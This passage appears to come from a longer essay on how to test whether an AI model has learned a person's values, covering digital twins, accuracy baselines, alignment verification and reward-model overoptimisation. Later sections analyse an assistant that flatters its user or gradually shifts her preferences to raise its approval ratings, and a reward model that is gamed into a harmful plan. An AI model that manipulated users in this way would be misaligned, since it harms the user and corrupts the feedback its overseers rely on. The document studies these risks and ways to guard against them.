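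People's accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than the rest. So an assistant can't tell whether to trust Ines's self-report by asking her how well she knows herself.

### What friends and family can add

Other people's opinions provide a check that doesn't rely on Ines's self-knowledge. In 2010, Simine Vazire tested people's ratings of themselves, and ratings by their friends and by strangers, against their behavior and test results in the laboratory. People judged their own anxiety better than their friends did, because much of it is invisible from outside. Friends were better at judging qualities such as intelligence, where people have a strong interest in thinking well of themselves. All three groups judged talkativeness, which anyone can see, about equally well.

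If values follow the same pattern, Ines should know best whether she stays late out of ambition or fear, but her husband may be a better judge of how caring she is. This is only a guess, because Vazire studied personality and abilities, which she could measure by observing behavior or giving a test. No such test exists for whether someone's family comes first.

The strangers in the study by Morris and colleagues are also a poor substitute for friends, since they saw only a list of choices. Ines's husband has years of evidence, some of which never appears in a chat log. But he has also heard her describe herself, so if he says that family comes first for her, he may be repeating what she told him. His rating is most useful when it is based on what he has seen, such as which appointments she cancels.

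Koo and colleagues decided against having outsiders rate the conversations, partly for privacy and partly because outsiders wouldn't know the history of the relationship. The other people in the chats know that history, so if everyone consented, researchers could ask Ines's manager and her sister how much achievement she shows toward each of them, and compare their answers with the two profiles. They should keep the answers separate, because averaging them would hide the differences between relationships that Value Faces is supposed to detect.

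## Testing the model on choices the person has not yet made

The checks described so far all depend on someone's opinion of Ines, whether her own, her husband's or a stranger's. Her assistant could instead test its model of her by predicting what she will do. At the end of March, it could write down how it expects her to answer 50 requests in April, such as to attend a dinner with clients or accompany a school trip as a parent. At the end of April, someone would count the correct predictions.

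Researchers call these held-out choices because the software does not see them while it builds the model. The software must also not influence the outcome. If the assistant declines the dinner on Ines's behalf and then predicts that she will stay at home, a correct prediction does not show that the model is accurate.

### Three ways to score the same predictions

Raw accuracy is the share of choices that a model predicts correctly. If the assistant gets 34 of the 50 requests right, its raw accuracy is 0.68. That number means little without a baseline. One common baseline predicts the answer most people give to each request, and another uses only demographic facts such as age, sex and occupation. If the majority answer has an accuracy of 0.60 for Ines, what the assistant learned about her has improved its accuracy by only 0.08 over that baseline.

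Ines can't predict herself perfectly either. Suppose she considers the same 50 requests again two weeks later and gives the same answer to 80% of them. This is her retest consistency, and researchers often divide a model's accuracy by it:

0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85

The result, called normalised accuracy, is easy to mistake for the share of correct predictions. It also makes the baseline look good, since the majority answer scores 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 without any information about Ines. A stricter measure is how much of the distance between the baseline and her own consistency the model covers:

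(0.68 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.40

So the same 34 correct predictions can appear as 68%, 85% or 40%.

### Simulating a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made normalised accuracy well known. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story and views on society. A language model then read each transcript and predicted that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Participants took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart.

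The original result was a normalised accuracy of about 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) compares with about 70% for simulations given only a person's demographics. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table shows their figures divided by the retest consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
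|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Demographics predicted people's answers hardly better than simply guessing the most common answer. The interview's predictive accuracy was halfway between that of guessing the most common answer and how consistent people were with their own answers, which is good evidence that the interview reveals something about the individual.

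Some of this success is closer to looking up an answer than to understanding a person. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the questions they scored, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. If Ines tells an interviewer that she goes to church every week, a correct prediction about her churchgoing shows only that the software can find that statement in the interview.

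The simulations did worse when participants had real money at stake. In five games, people made choices such as how to divide a sum with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Simulations based on demographics were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When people repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible.

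Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without capturing how those values affect behavior when incentives change. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict choices from a value profile. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of people, so they deserve credit for reporting this failure in their abstract.

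### When the majority answer wins

A benchmark in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (October 2024) shows why the baseline matters. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues turned answers to the World Values Survey into statements such as "I rarely attend religious services". They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to 200 statements from one person and asked it to choose that person's statements on 39 other questions.

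In the easier version of the test, which grouped similar answers together, GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics and 63.5% with 200 statements. Always predicting the majority answer was right 65.0% of the time. A program that found the people with the most similar answers and predicted what most of them had said reached 73.7%, so the statements contained useful information that GPT-4o did not use. Models that Jiang and colleagues trained on the survey reached up to 74.7%.

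GPT-4o is an old model, and its score shows little about current ones. The lookup program is still a useful comparison for any system said to understand an individual's values, because the program has no understanding of them.

### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person, based on a large amount of information about them. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and more. They held back 88 questions, mostly from well-known experiments on judgement and a study of prices, and had the twins answer those.

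Dividing the twins' accuracy of 71.7% by the retest consistency of 81.7% gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.88. But random guessing scored 59.2%, or 0.72 after the same division. Guessing scores this high because close predictions get partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction that is one point off counts as 83% accurate.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

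| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Predictions based on 500 answers were no more accurate than predictions based on 14 demographic facts. They did correlate better with the truth, though the correlation of 0.197 is low. The two measures can give different results because accuracy depends on how far each prediction is from the truth, while correlation reflects whether a model puts people in the right order. Suppose Ines rates a promotion's importance to her as 2 out of 7, and a similar colleague rates it 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is one point off each time. A model that predicts 3 for Ines and 5 for her colleague is also one point off each time, but it correctly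 predicts that the colleague cares more.

The twins also differed from one another less than people do on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. They did worse on questions where one answer looks socially better, apparently because they tended to give that answer. Questions about values are often like this.

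### Why the results conflict

Other tests have produced much higher correlations. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best version reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found.

Correlations are hard to compare unless researchers calculate them in the same way. Peng and colleagues explain that Park and colleagues originally calculated theirs across the questions one person answered, whereas Peng's team calculated its own across people for each question. A model can get a high correlation across questions just by predicting that each person rates kindness above power, since nearly everyone does.

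That doesn't explain every difference. Park and colleagues' best simulations matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the answers of a model with no personal information 64% of the time, so they resembled the person more. Peng and colleagues found the opposite. Newer language models may account for part of this difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation in any of their versions was 0.23.

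The similarity between the test questions and the data the model was given probably matters more. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from interviews and other survey answers, and the German twins also predicted answers from the same survey that supplied their data. Peng and colleagues tested new subjects, from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm. The failure on the economic games also fits this explanation. The German result is the best of 60 combinations of model and method, so it is somewhat optimistic.

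If a model predicts new answers well because the new questions resemble the old ones, it could predict Ines's answers to a second questionnaire about work but fail to predict what she does when her father needs to move in with her. An assistant's designers should test the model on both kinds of choice and report the results separately.

### How often people contradict themselves

Retest consistency varies a great deal between kinds of choice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and whether elderly relatives depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details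 reordered to make the pairs harder to recognize.

Individuals gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it in roughly 10% to 18% of cases on controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger study never contradicted themselves on a repeated pair, and a few chose each option equally often on a controversial one.

People took longer over the answers that differed from their usual one, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. On one pair of patients, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. People were also less consistent when the two patients ranked nearly equal by their own priorities, which the researchers estimated from all their choices. Someone torn between two patients may have stable values and still choose differently on different days.

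Boerstler and colleagues think that people also changed the way they decided. They trained a separate model on each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs. Models of different people agreed on 73.4%, and models of a simulated person who always followed the same rules agreed on 88.6%. But the simulated person never made a mistake, so the lower agreement for real people could come from applying fixed rules inconsistently. To show that the rules had changed, the researchers would need to compare real people with a simulated person who has fixed rules but is realistically inconsistent in applying them.

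### Telling noise from a change of mind

An assistant should treat random inconsistency differently from a change of mind. Suppose it asks Ines six times over three months whether she would take a job abroad. If she answers "yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes", she is probably undecided, but if she answers "yes, yes, yes, no, no, no", she has probably changed her mind. The assistant couldn't tell these cases apart from only two answers, because a yes followed by a no could come from either series.

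With more people and questions, researchers can compare answers repeated after different intervals. Random inconsistency should be about the same after an hour as after two months, while real changes accumulate over time. A real change should also affect related answers. If Ines has decided against moving because her father is ill, she will probably also turn down a long business trip, and she can explain why. Temporary influences, such as the short-lived shift that Rahman and colleagues found after people talked to a chatbot, are harder to classify.

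The distinction affects the highest score a model can reach. Suppose Ines gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, independently each time. Two of her answers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If the probability p that she gives her usual answer is 0.90, her retest consistency is 0.82. A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so it can predict her answers better than her own earlier answers do. The highest possible accuracy can therefore exceed retest consistency, which normalised accuracy treats as the ceiling. If retest consistency is 0.80, the highest possible accuracy lies between 0.80 and 0.89. It is 0.80 if she is certain about most questions and answers the rest at random, and 0.89 if she is slightly unsure about all of them. With a ceiling of 0.89, the assistant's raw accuracy of 0.68 gives a normalised accuracy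 of 0.77 instead of 0.85.

A real change of mind doesn't limit a model's accuracy in this way. If Ines consistently favored moving in March and consistently opposed it in May, a model with up-to-date information could predict her perfectly both times. A model that still relied on her March chats would be wrong repeatedly in May. Dividing its score by her low consistency between March and May would hide errors caused by outdated information.

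### A short test that covers every decision

Predicting 50 choices correctly doesn't guarantee that the assistant will get the next one right. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) worked out when a short test, which they compare to a driving test, can provide such a guarantee. They define a robot as exactly aligned with a person if it always acts optimally according to that person's reward function.

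Suppose Ines's values can be written as a simple rule that a unit of family counts twice as much as a unit of career. Her assistant will have to make four decisions for her.

| Proposal | Effect on career | Effect on family | Value to Ines | Assistant agrees if it weighs family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business trip | +3 | −2 | −1, so decline | more than 1.5 times as much as career |
| Late meeting | +3 | −1 | +1, so accept | less than 3 times as much |
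| Weekend course | +2 | −3 | −4, so decline | more than 0.67 times as much |
| Evening phone call | +4 | −1 | +2, so accept | less than 4 times as much |

An assistant that prefers to decline the trip and accept the meeting must weigh family between 1.5 and 3 times as heavily as career. It will also be right about the course and the phone call, so two questions are enough to verify all four decisions. Brown and colleagues' method works the same way with more values and longer sequences of actions. Each of the person's preferences rules out some possible reward functions, and the test needs only the preferences that rule out reward functions the others don't.

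The test works without revealing the assistant's exact weights, but it covers only the decisions its designers considered. If someone later offers Ines a project worth +5 for career and −2 for family, she would want to accept it. An assistant that weighs family 2.8 times as heavily as career would pass the test but decline the project. Brown and colleagues prove that two carefully constructed test environments can cover an unlimited set of environments, although they call this initial theory.

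Their guarantee of exact alignment also requires several assumptions:

- The robot always acts in the best way according to some reward function of its own.
- That function is a weighted sum of features, such as career and family, and the person's values use the same features.
- The tester knows the person's reward function.
- The tester can ask what the robot prefers, or inspect its rewards. Watching what it does isn't enough, because a robot that cares about nothing might decline the trip by chance.

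The third assumption is the hardest to meet here, because Ines's values are what the assistant is trying to find out. Brown and colleagues suggest inferring a person's reward function from their preferences, then generating the test from the result. Any mistake in the inferred function becomes part of the test, and an assistant with the same mistake will pass. Brown and colleagues also used a simulated driving task to try an approximate test for people who can't state their values.

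The findings on kidney patients add a practical difficulty, because people contradict themselves most on close calls, and the two questions used to certify the assistant are the closest calls in the table, with values of −1 and +1. Boerstler and colleagues likewise say that difficult choices reveal the most about someone's priorities but get the least stable answers. A tester should ask Ines the two questions several times, on different days, before using them to pass or fail the assistant.

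### When prediction and approval disagree

A model can predict Ines's choices well without having identified her values, as the three explanations of her work trips showed. It helps to compare its predictions with her verdict.

| | She accepts the profile | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **It predicts her choices well** | The profile probably describes something real that she recognizes. If the choices were survey answers, both results may reflect her self-image | It may have captured habits she disowns, or pressure from her manager. It may also predict well but describe her values in the wrong words |
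| **It predicts her choices poorly** | It may suit almost anyone, flatter her, or describe ideals she doesn't live up to | It is probably wrong, unless her choices are mostly noise or she has recently changed her mind |

"Well" in this table should mean better than both a prediction from demographics and a guess of the majority answer. Otherwise, a profile of the average person could be placed in the top row.

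Ines might reject "career comes first" even though it correctly predicts that she will stay late at work on most evenings. Whether the assistant should act on a habit she disowns is a separate question, but it can try to find out why she stays late. If she does so just as often when her manager is on holiday, fear of the manager is a less likely reason.

A person might warmly approve "family comes first" in her profile even though the profile fails to predict her choices. The profile could still accurately describe an ideal she holds. To check, the assistant could ask her which of last month's choices she regrets. If she mostly regrets the evenings she missed at home, the profile describes a standard she holds herself to. If she regrets nothing in particular, the profile is more likely to be flattering than accurate.

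There is little evidence of how common each combination is. *Identity from the Outside* points out that Park and colleagues based their results on matches with recorded answers and used no human judges. Yun and colleagues came closer to measuring both. Their software predicted questionnaire answers it hadn't seen, and participants then judged the results, but it predicted self-reports, not choices.

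Li and colleagues also had both kinds of evidence, for descriptions that people wrote themselves. Their participants lowered their ratings after seeing the test cases, so people may judge a profile more accurately if they see some of the decisions it has to predict.

A study could set aside a month of choices from a few hundred people, show each person their own profile and a similar stranger's, and ask whether each one fits. It could then compare how much the accepted and rejected profiles improve on predictions of those choices from demographics alone. If the accepted profiles predict no better, a "yes" gives an assistant no information about how someone will choose, although it may still reflect how they would like to choose.

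## What counts as success once a system acts on the model

Suppose Ines recognizes her profile and the assistant predicts her choices well. The assistant still has to use its model, for example to plan her summer. The choices it predicted were between options she meets in ordinary life, but when it plans, it searches for the option its model scores highest, which may be one the model has very little data on.

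### How one error can decide the outcome

Suppose the assistant can choose among 1,000 plans. It scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 8 to Ines. The last plan would cancel her Sunday visits to her father, which she has never mentioned. It is worth −5 to her, but the model gives it a 10. The average error is tiny:

15 / 1,000 = 0.015

But the assistant picks the plan with the highest score, so Ines gets a plan worth −5 instead of 8. Researchers call this 13-point loss regret. A model that scored every plan 2 points too high would have an average error 133 times as large but cause no regret, because the best plan would still score highest.

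The danger grows as the assistant considers more plans. If it considers 10 at random, there is a 1% chance that the bad one is among them. If it considers 100, the chance is 10%, and if it considers them all, it is certain to choose the bad one.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how misleading a reward model can become once a system optimises for it:

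error after optimisation ≤ C · √(mean squared error in training)

The factor C measures how far the system's behavior has moved from the examples that the reward model learned from, and it is 1 if nothing has changed. In Ines's case, the root mean squared error is 0.474. If all 1,000 plans were equally common in training and the assistant now always chooses one of them, C is √1,000, or 31.6. The limit is therefore 0.474 × 31.6 = 15, which equals the error on the plan it chose. So a low training error guarantees good results only while the system stays close to the training examples. If the bad plan had never appeared in training, the theorem would not apply.

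This is a worst case, and experiments show a looser connection between accuracy and results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. Each model in turn stood in for human judgement while the researchers optimised a chatbot for each of the others. More accurate reward models generally led to better chatbots, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the chatbot wrote several answers and the reward model picked the best, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning, which optimises harder. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. No people judged the answers, so the experiment shows how errors spread through training but doesn't measure user satisfaction.

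Other results are more encouraging. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its accuracy test strongly predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of optimising imperfect rewards in thousands of small simulated worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The paper also derives a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the fall.

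Companies usually penalise a chatbot during training for moving too far from its earlier behavior, which keeps C low. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty can fail when a reward model occasionally overestimates an answer by an enormous amount. Capping the reward model's scores prevents this.

It also helps to test the cases that optimisation will favour. For reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues' most informative tests compared very good answers with middling ones, because optimisation pushes a chatbot towards answers near the top. Ines's assistant could show her the plans it scores highest, particularly the unusual ones, before carrying any of them out. *R-Align* (2026) suggests checking the model's reasons as well. Among reward models that explain their judgements, accuracy alone only weakly predicted results after training, but a score that also took the reasons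 into account had correlations above 0.9 with those results.

### What a pooled model learns

A company that trains one reward model on feedback from many users has a further problem, because the model learns values that no particular person holds. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

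Suppose 80 of 100 students would each gain 1 point from reading the other content, while the remaining 20 would each gain 20 points from reading about the grant. The total benefit is 80 points for the other content and 400 for the grant. But a comparison records only which one a student preferred, so the data show 80 preferences for the other content and 20 for the grant. Under the logistic formula, these data look the same as those from a single typical user who mildly prefers the other content and chooses by mistake one time in five.

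Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this kind of training ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. Users can exploit this rule, as voters can, by rating the closest rival to their favorite answer worse than they really think it is.

The same thing can happen with feedback from one person. If Ines gives 70% of her ratings at the office, and the software doesn't record where she was, the model will mostly learn what she wants at work. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, and they address it by estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that different people, or the same person in different situations, would rate the answer differently. The assistant can then ask Ines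 whether she wants help as an employee or as a mother, though this doesn't settle whose opinion should count when people disagree.

### Advice based on a value profile

Giving each user a separate value profile avoids pooling. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested whether a chatbot's advice can reflect such profiles. They used 152 profiles from Americans who had completed Schwartz's questionnaire, and they had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict.

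For each dilemma, their software multiplies the user's score for each value by the value's relevance, rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores are relative to the user's own average. If Ines has 0.8 for caring and −0.2 for achievement, and both are fully relevant to a promotion, the software prompts the chatbot to emphasize caring and play down achievement. A second language model then rates which values the answer expresses, and the researchers compare its ratings with the user's profile.

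| What the chatbot had to work with | Rank correlation with the user's profile | Logical quality, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Only the values relevant to the dilemma | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The relevant values, plus extra training to express them | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Giving the chatbot only the relevant values worked better than giving it the whole profile, and demographics did not help. The chatbot did worst for people who care most about power and achievement, perhaps because its ordinary training favors kind and cautious answers.

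But these figures measure only how well the answers expressed the intended values, as judged by a language model. An answer can easily score well by naming the values. When 51 people rated the intended values in some of the answers, they gave them 4.62 out of 6 in the personalised answers and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. The difference is statistically significant but so small that many users might not notice it. The researchers didn't run this test on their strongest method. Another 52 people, who judged logical quality, rated the most heavily personalised answers slightly lower than the ordinary ones.

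Nobody in the study said whether they preferred advice that matched their own profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh explain that such a judgement would mix values with other qualities of the answer. This is a fair reason not to rely on preference alone, but we still need to know whether people prefer matching advice. Ines may want advice on the promotion that gives her career more weight than she usually does, because she already knows the case for her family.

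*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models in a similar way. A language model wrote two answers to a user's question, one that met that user's particular wishes and one that avoided them. The best reward model chose the first about 76% of the time. However, the main test gave the reward models no information about the user, so it measures how well general judgments of quality predict personal wishes. The human annotators who checked the answers were not the users who had asked the questions.

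Better evidence comes from people who set their own priorities. In two experiments (141 and 250 participants) reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose how much weight their social media feeds should give to each of Schwartz's values. The resulting feeds matched their personal values and differed substantially from feeds designed to keep people engaged. The experiments show that real people can use values to control software, but they are weaker evidence about inferred profiles because participants set the weights themselves.

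Researchers could borrow the design of *PRISM-X* (2026) to test whether users prefer advice based on an inferred profile. *PRISM-X* brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers in the earlier PRISM study. Each person talked to four models, including an ordinary one and two personalised from that person's earlier data, then compared them and stated the most they would pay for each. A study of value profiles should add a model personalised for a similar stranger, since people may like advice just because it sounds personal.

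### When approval becomes the target

Ines's approval is evidence about the assistant as long as testers only measure it. If they also train the assistant to increase her approval, it becomes less informative, because the assistant can raise it by flattering her as well as by learning more about her. The experiments on false acceptance showed that people often approve profiles that are pleasant rather than accurate.

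The assistant could also change Ines until she fits its model. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this mathematically. They let a person's preferences change, partly in response to what the system does, and ask which behavior then earns the most reward.

Suppose Ines puts family first and rates her assistant's plans 6 out of 10 each month, because family life is hard to plan. If she put career first, she would rate them 9. The assistant could spend a month persuading her to make that change, which would annoy her and lower her rating for that month to 3.

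| | First month | Each later month | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant serves her present priorities | 6 | 6 | 72 |
| It persuades her to put career first | 3 | 9 | 102 |
| The same year of persuasion, rated by her original priorities | 3 | 2 | 25 |

Over one month, the assistant gets a lower total rating if it persuades her to change, and over two months the total is the same either way. Over any longer period, it gets a higher total by changing her. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a person would reliably give higher ratings after being influenced, a system that maximises those ratings over a long enough period has an incentive to influence them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever raises the ratings.

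Shortening the period doesn't solve the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead will keep using misleading headlines, because they get clicks today and lose a website its readers' trust only later. Asking people for a verdict at the end is worse, since the original Ines then has no say. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles this, because people rate an answer after it may have persuaded them. They suggest that this is part of why chatbots flatter people.

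An assistant that changed Ines in this way would pass nearly all the tests in the earlier sections. She would reject a stranger's profile, sincerely approve her own, "career first", and make the choices it predicts. Her profile would also be true. Researchers could detect the change only from records made before she used the assistant, and those records couldn't show that the assistant had caused it. To show that, they would need to compare the assistant's users with similar people who didn't use it.

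Some evidence suggests that chatbots can shift people's values, but nothing here shows that training them for approval makes them do so on purpose. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found was short-lived, and people's priorities generally change over years. An assistant that Ines uses every day might have a more lasting effect, or she might get used to it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matching someone's values is probably also more persuasive, so the same profile could help a company sell her something.

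A simple precaution is not to train the assistant on the verdicts that testers collect to evaluate it. Otherwise, a rising approval rate could mean that the assistant has become more accurate, more flattering or more manipulative.

### Five standards of success

People have to decide what the assistant should achieve before they can judge whether it works. There are at least five reasonable goals.

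A system could count as successful if it matches Ines's choices. Others can observe these choices, she gives something up to make them, and nobody else has to judge what is good for her. For routine tasks, such as ordering her usual groceries, matching her choices is probably all she wants. But people choose many things only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly a system can go wrong if it confuses means with ends.

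In a version of their example, Ines dislikes planning holidays, so an evening of planning is worth −1 to her, but a day of holiday is worth 50. On average, she has 100 ordinary days, worth 0, before each evening of planning and the holiday that follows, which gives her 49 / 102 = 0.48 points a day. Suppose the assistant sees her choose to plan and concludes that she likes it slightly, at +1. By its scores, her usual routine earns 51 / 102 = 0.5 points a day, while planning every evening and never leaving earns 1. The assistant therefore keeps her planning forever, which is worth −1 a day to her, the worst possible result.

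In the earlier exam example, the extra reward for a step towards a goal cancelled out over time, but here the assistant can collect it repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning rewards from comparisons produces this mistake when people choose with the future in mind. Their proof that the mistake leads to disaster covers only the small example, but many real goals are similarly rare and require tedious preparation.

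The assistant could count as successful if it acts on the values Ines states. She has a right to say what her life is for, and her statement can include ideals she fails to live up to. She can also read it and correct it. But statements become outdated. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on what he wanted at the start. If he began with unhealthy ways of thinking that he approved of, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, although he might have come to question them without it. Short statements also leave out trade-offs. The assistant can't tell from "family first" whether Ines should miss one school play to double her salary.

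An assistant can be judged by whether it does what Ines would want if she were fully informed. A pregnant woman who asks for a headache remedy wants one that is safe for her baby, even if she doesn't say so, and any good adviser takes that into account. But nobody can observe the fully informed Ines, so somebody has to decide which facts she should know and which of her opinions count as mistakes, and they could easily substitute their own values for hers. Some use of this standard is hard to avoid, but an assistant that uses it to overrule her on how to live is being paternalistic.

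**Reflective endorsement.** Ines can instead do the reflecting herself. By this standard, the assistant succeeds if she still approves of what it did after learning the relevant facts, waiting a while and thinking again. This guards against flattery and passing moods, and it relies on a person who actually exists. Yet a lasting change of mind can come from manipulation as well as from good reasons. Reflection may also not lead to a single verdict. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. His earlier self endorses the encouragement and his later self doesn't, and more reflection by either won't make them agree.

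If nobody knows which of these standards is right, the assistant can at least avoid acting as though it knew, and stay open to correction. Suppose it is 80% sure that Ines wants to go on a work trip. Say that the value to her is 10 for booking a trip she wants, −60 for booking one she doesn't want, and −1 for being asked. Booking without asking has an average value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, while asking first and booking only if she says yes averages 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If the assistant were wrongly certain that she wanted to go, it would have no reason to ask.

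But being willing to accept corrections only helps with mistakes that Ines notices, and the assistant still has to decide what to do in the meantime. It is also unclear whose corrections should take priority. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and then asks it for fast food. If it obeys the second request, it ignores the instruction she gave to protect herself. Carroll and colleagues also consider a very cautious rule, under which a system acts only if every version of the person would prefer the result to no action. When the versions disagree strongly, such a system may never act.

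The tests from earlier sections apply to different standards:

| Standard | Useful tests | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices | Predicting held-out choices, compared with the majority answer and her own consistency | Whether she wanted what she chose for its own sake |
| Her stated values | Her earlier self-report, her verdict on her own and a stranger's profile, and whether editing the profile changes the plans | How she would weigh her values in a new situation |
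| Her informed wishes | Giving her the missing facts and asking again | Which facts nobody thought to mention |
| Reflective endorsement | Asking again after weeks or months, including a period without the assistant | Whether a stable answer came from reflection or from influence |
| Correctability | Planting errors to see whether she finds them, then checking that a correction changes later behavior | Which mistakes she will never notice |

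An assistant can do well by one standard and badly by another, so "aligned with the user's values" means little until its designers name the standard. Of the five standards, correctability seems the best minimum requirement, because a correctable system can recover from misunderstanding the other four. It works best together with reflective endorsement, so that corrections move the system toward what the user would endorse on reflection.

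All five also concern Ines alone, although her choices affect her daughter, her father and the people she works with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people affected should agree on these norms. A good human assistant, for example, wouldn't lie to a client even if her employer wanted her to. Such norms would protect other people and let the system rely less on inferring one person's values. But they leave many choices open, such as how Ines should divide her evenings between her work and her daughter.

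### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How well a system must know someone's values depends on how much it will do based on them. In narrow value learning, the system learns what a person wants in a particular task, such as which flights she prefers. In ambitious value learning, it tries to learn her values completely enough that a powerful system could safely pursue them without further help.

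Narrow learning can tolerate a lot of error. An assistant that books flights chooses among familiar options, so the factor C in Tang and colleagues' formula stays small, and Ines can cancel a bad booking. She doesn't have to decide whether career or family comes first in her life. If the assistant is wrong about why she prefers morning flights, the mistake may never harm her.

An ambitious system would search through ways of living that no one has tried, where its model has the least evidence and a single overestimate can do the most damage. It would also need evidence of what Ines would think of a life that changed her values, and the questionnaires, chats and choices described so far provide far too little of it.

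One proposal is for the system to learn about Ines in two stages. It would first find out only how she wants to work out her values, for example with time to think, people to talk to and no pressure from the AI. It would then learn the rest from how she lives and what she decides under those conditions. This replaces a very hard question with an easier one, but it assumes she knows which conditions are good for her thinking. She might insist on avoiding all persuasion, for instance, and so never hear an argument she would later have been glad to hear.
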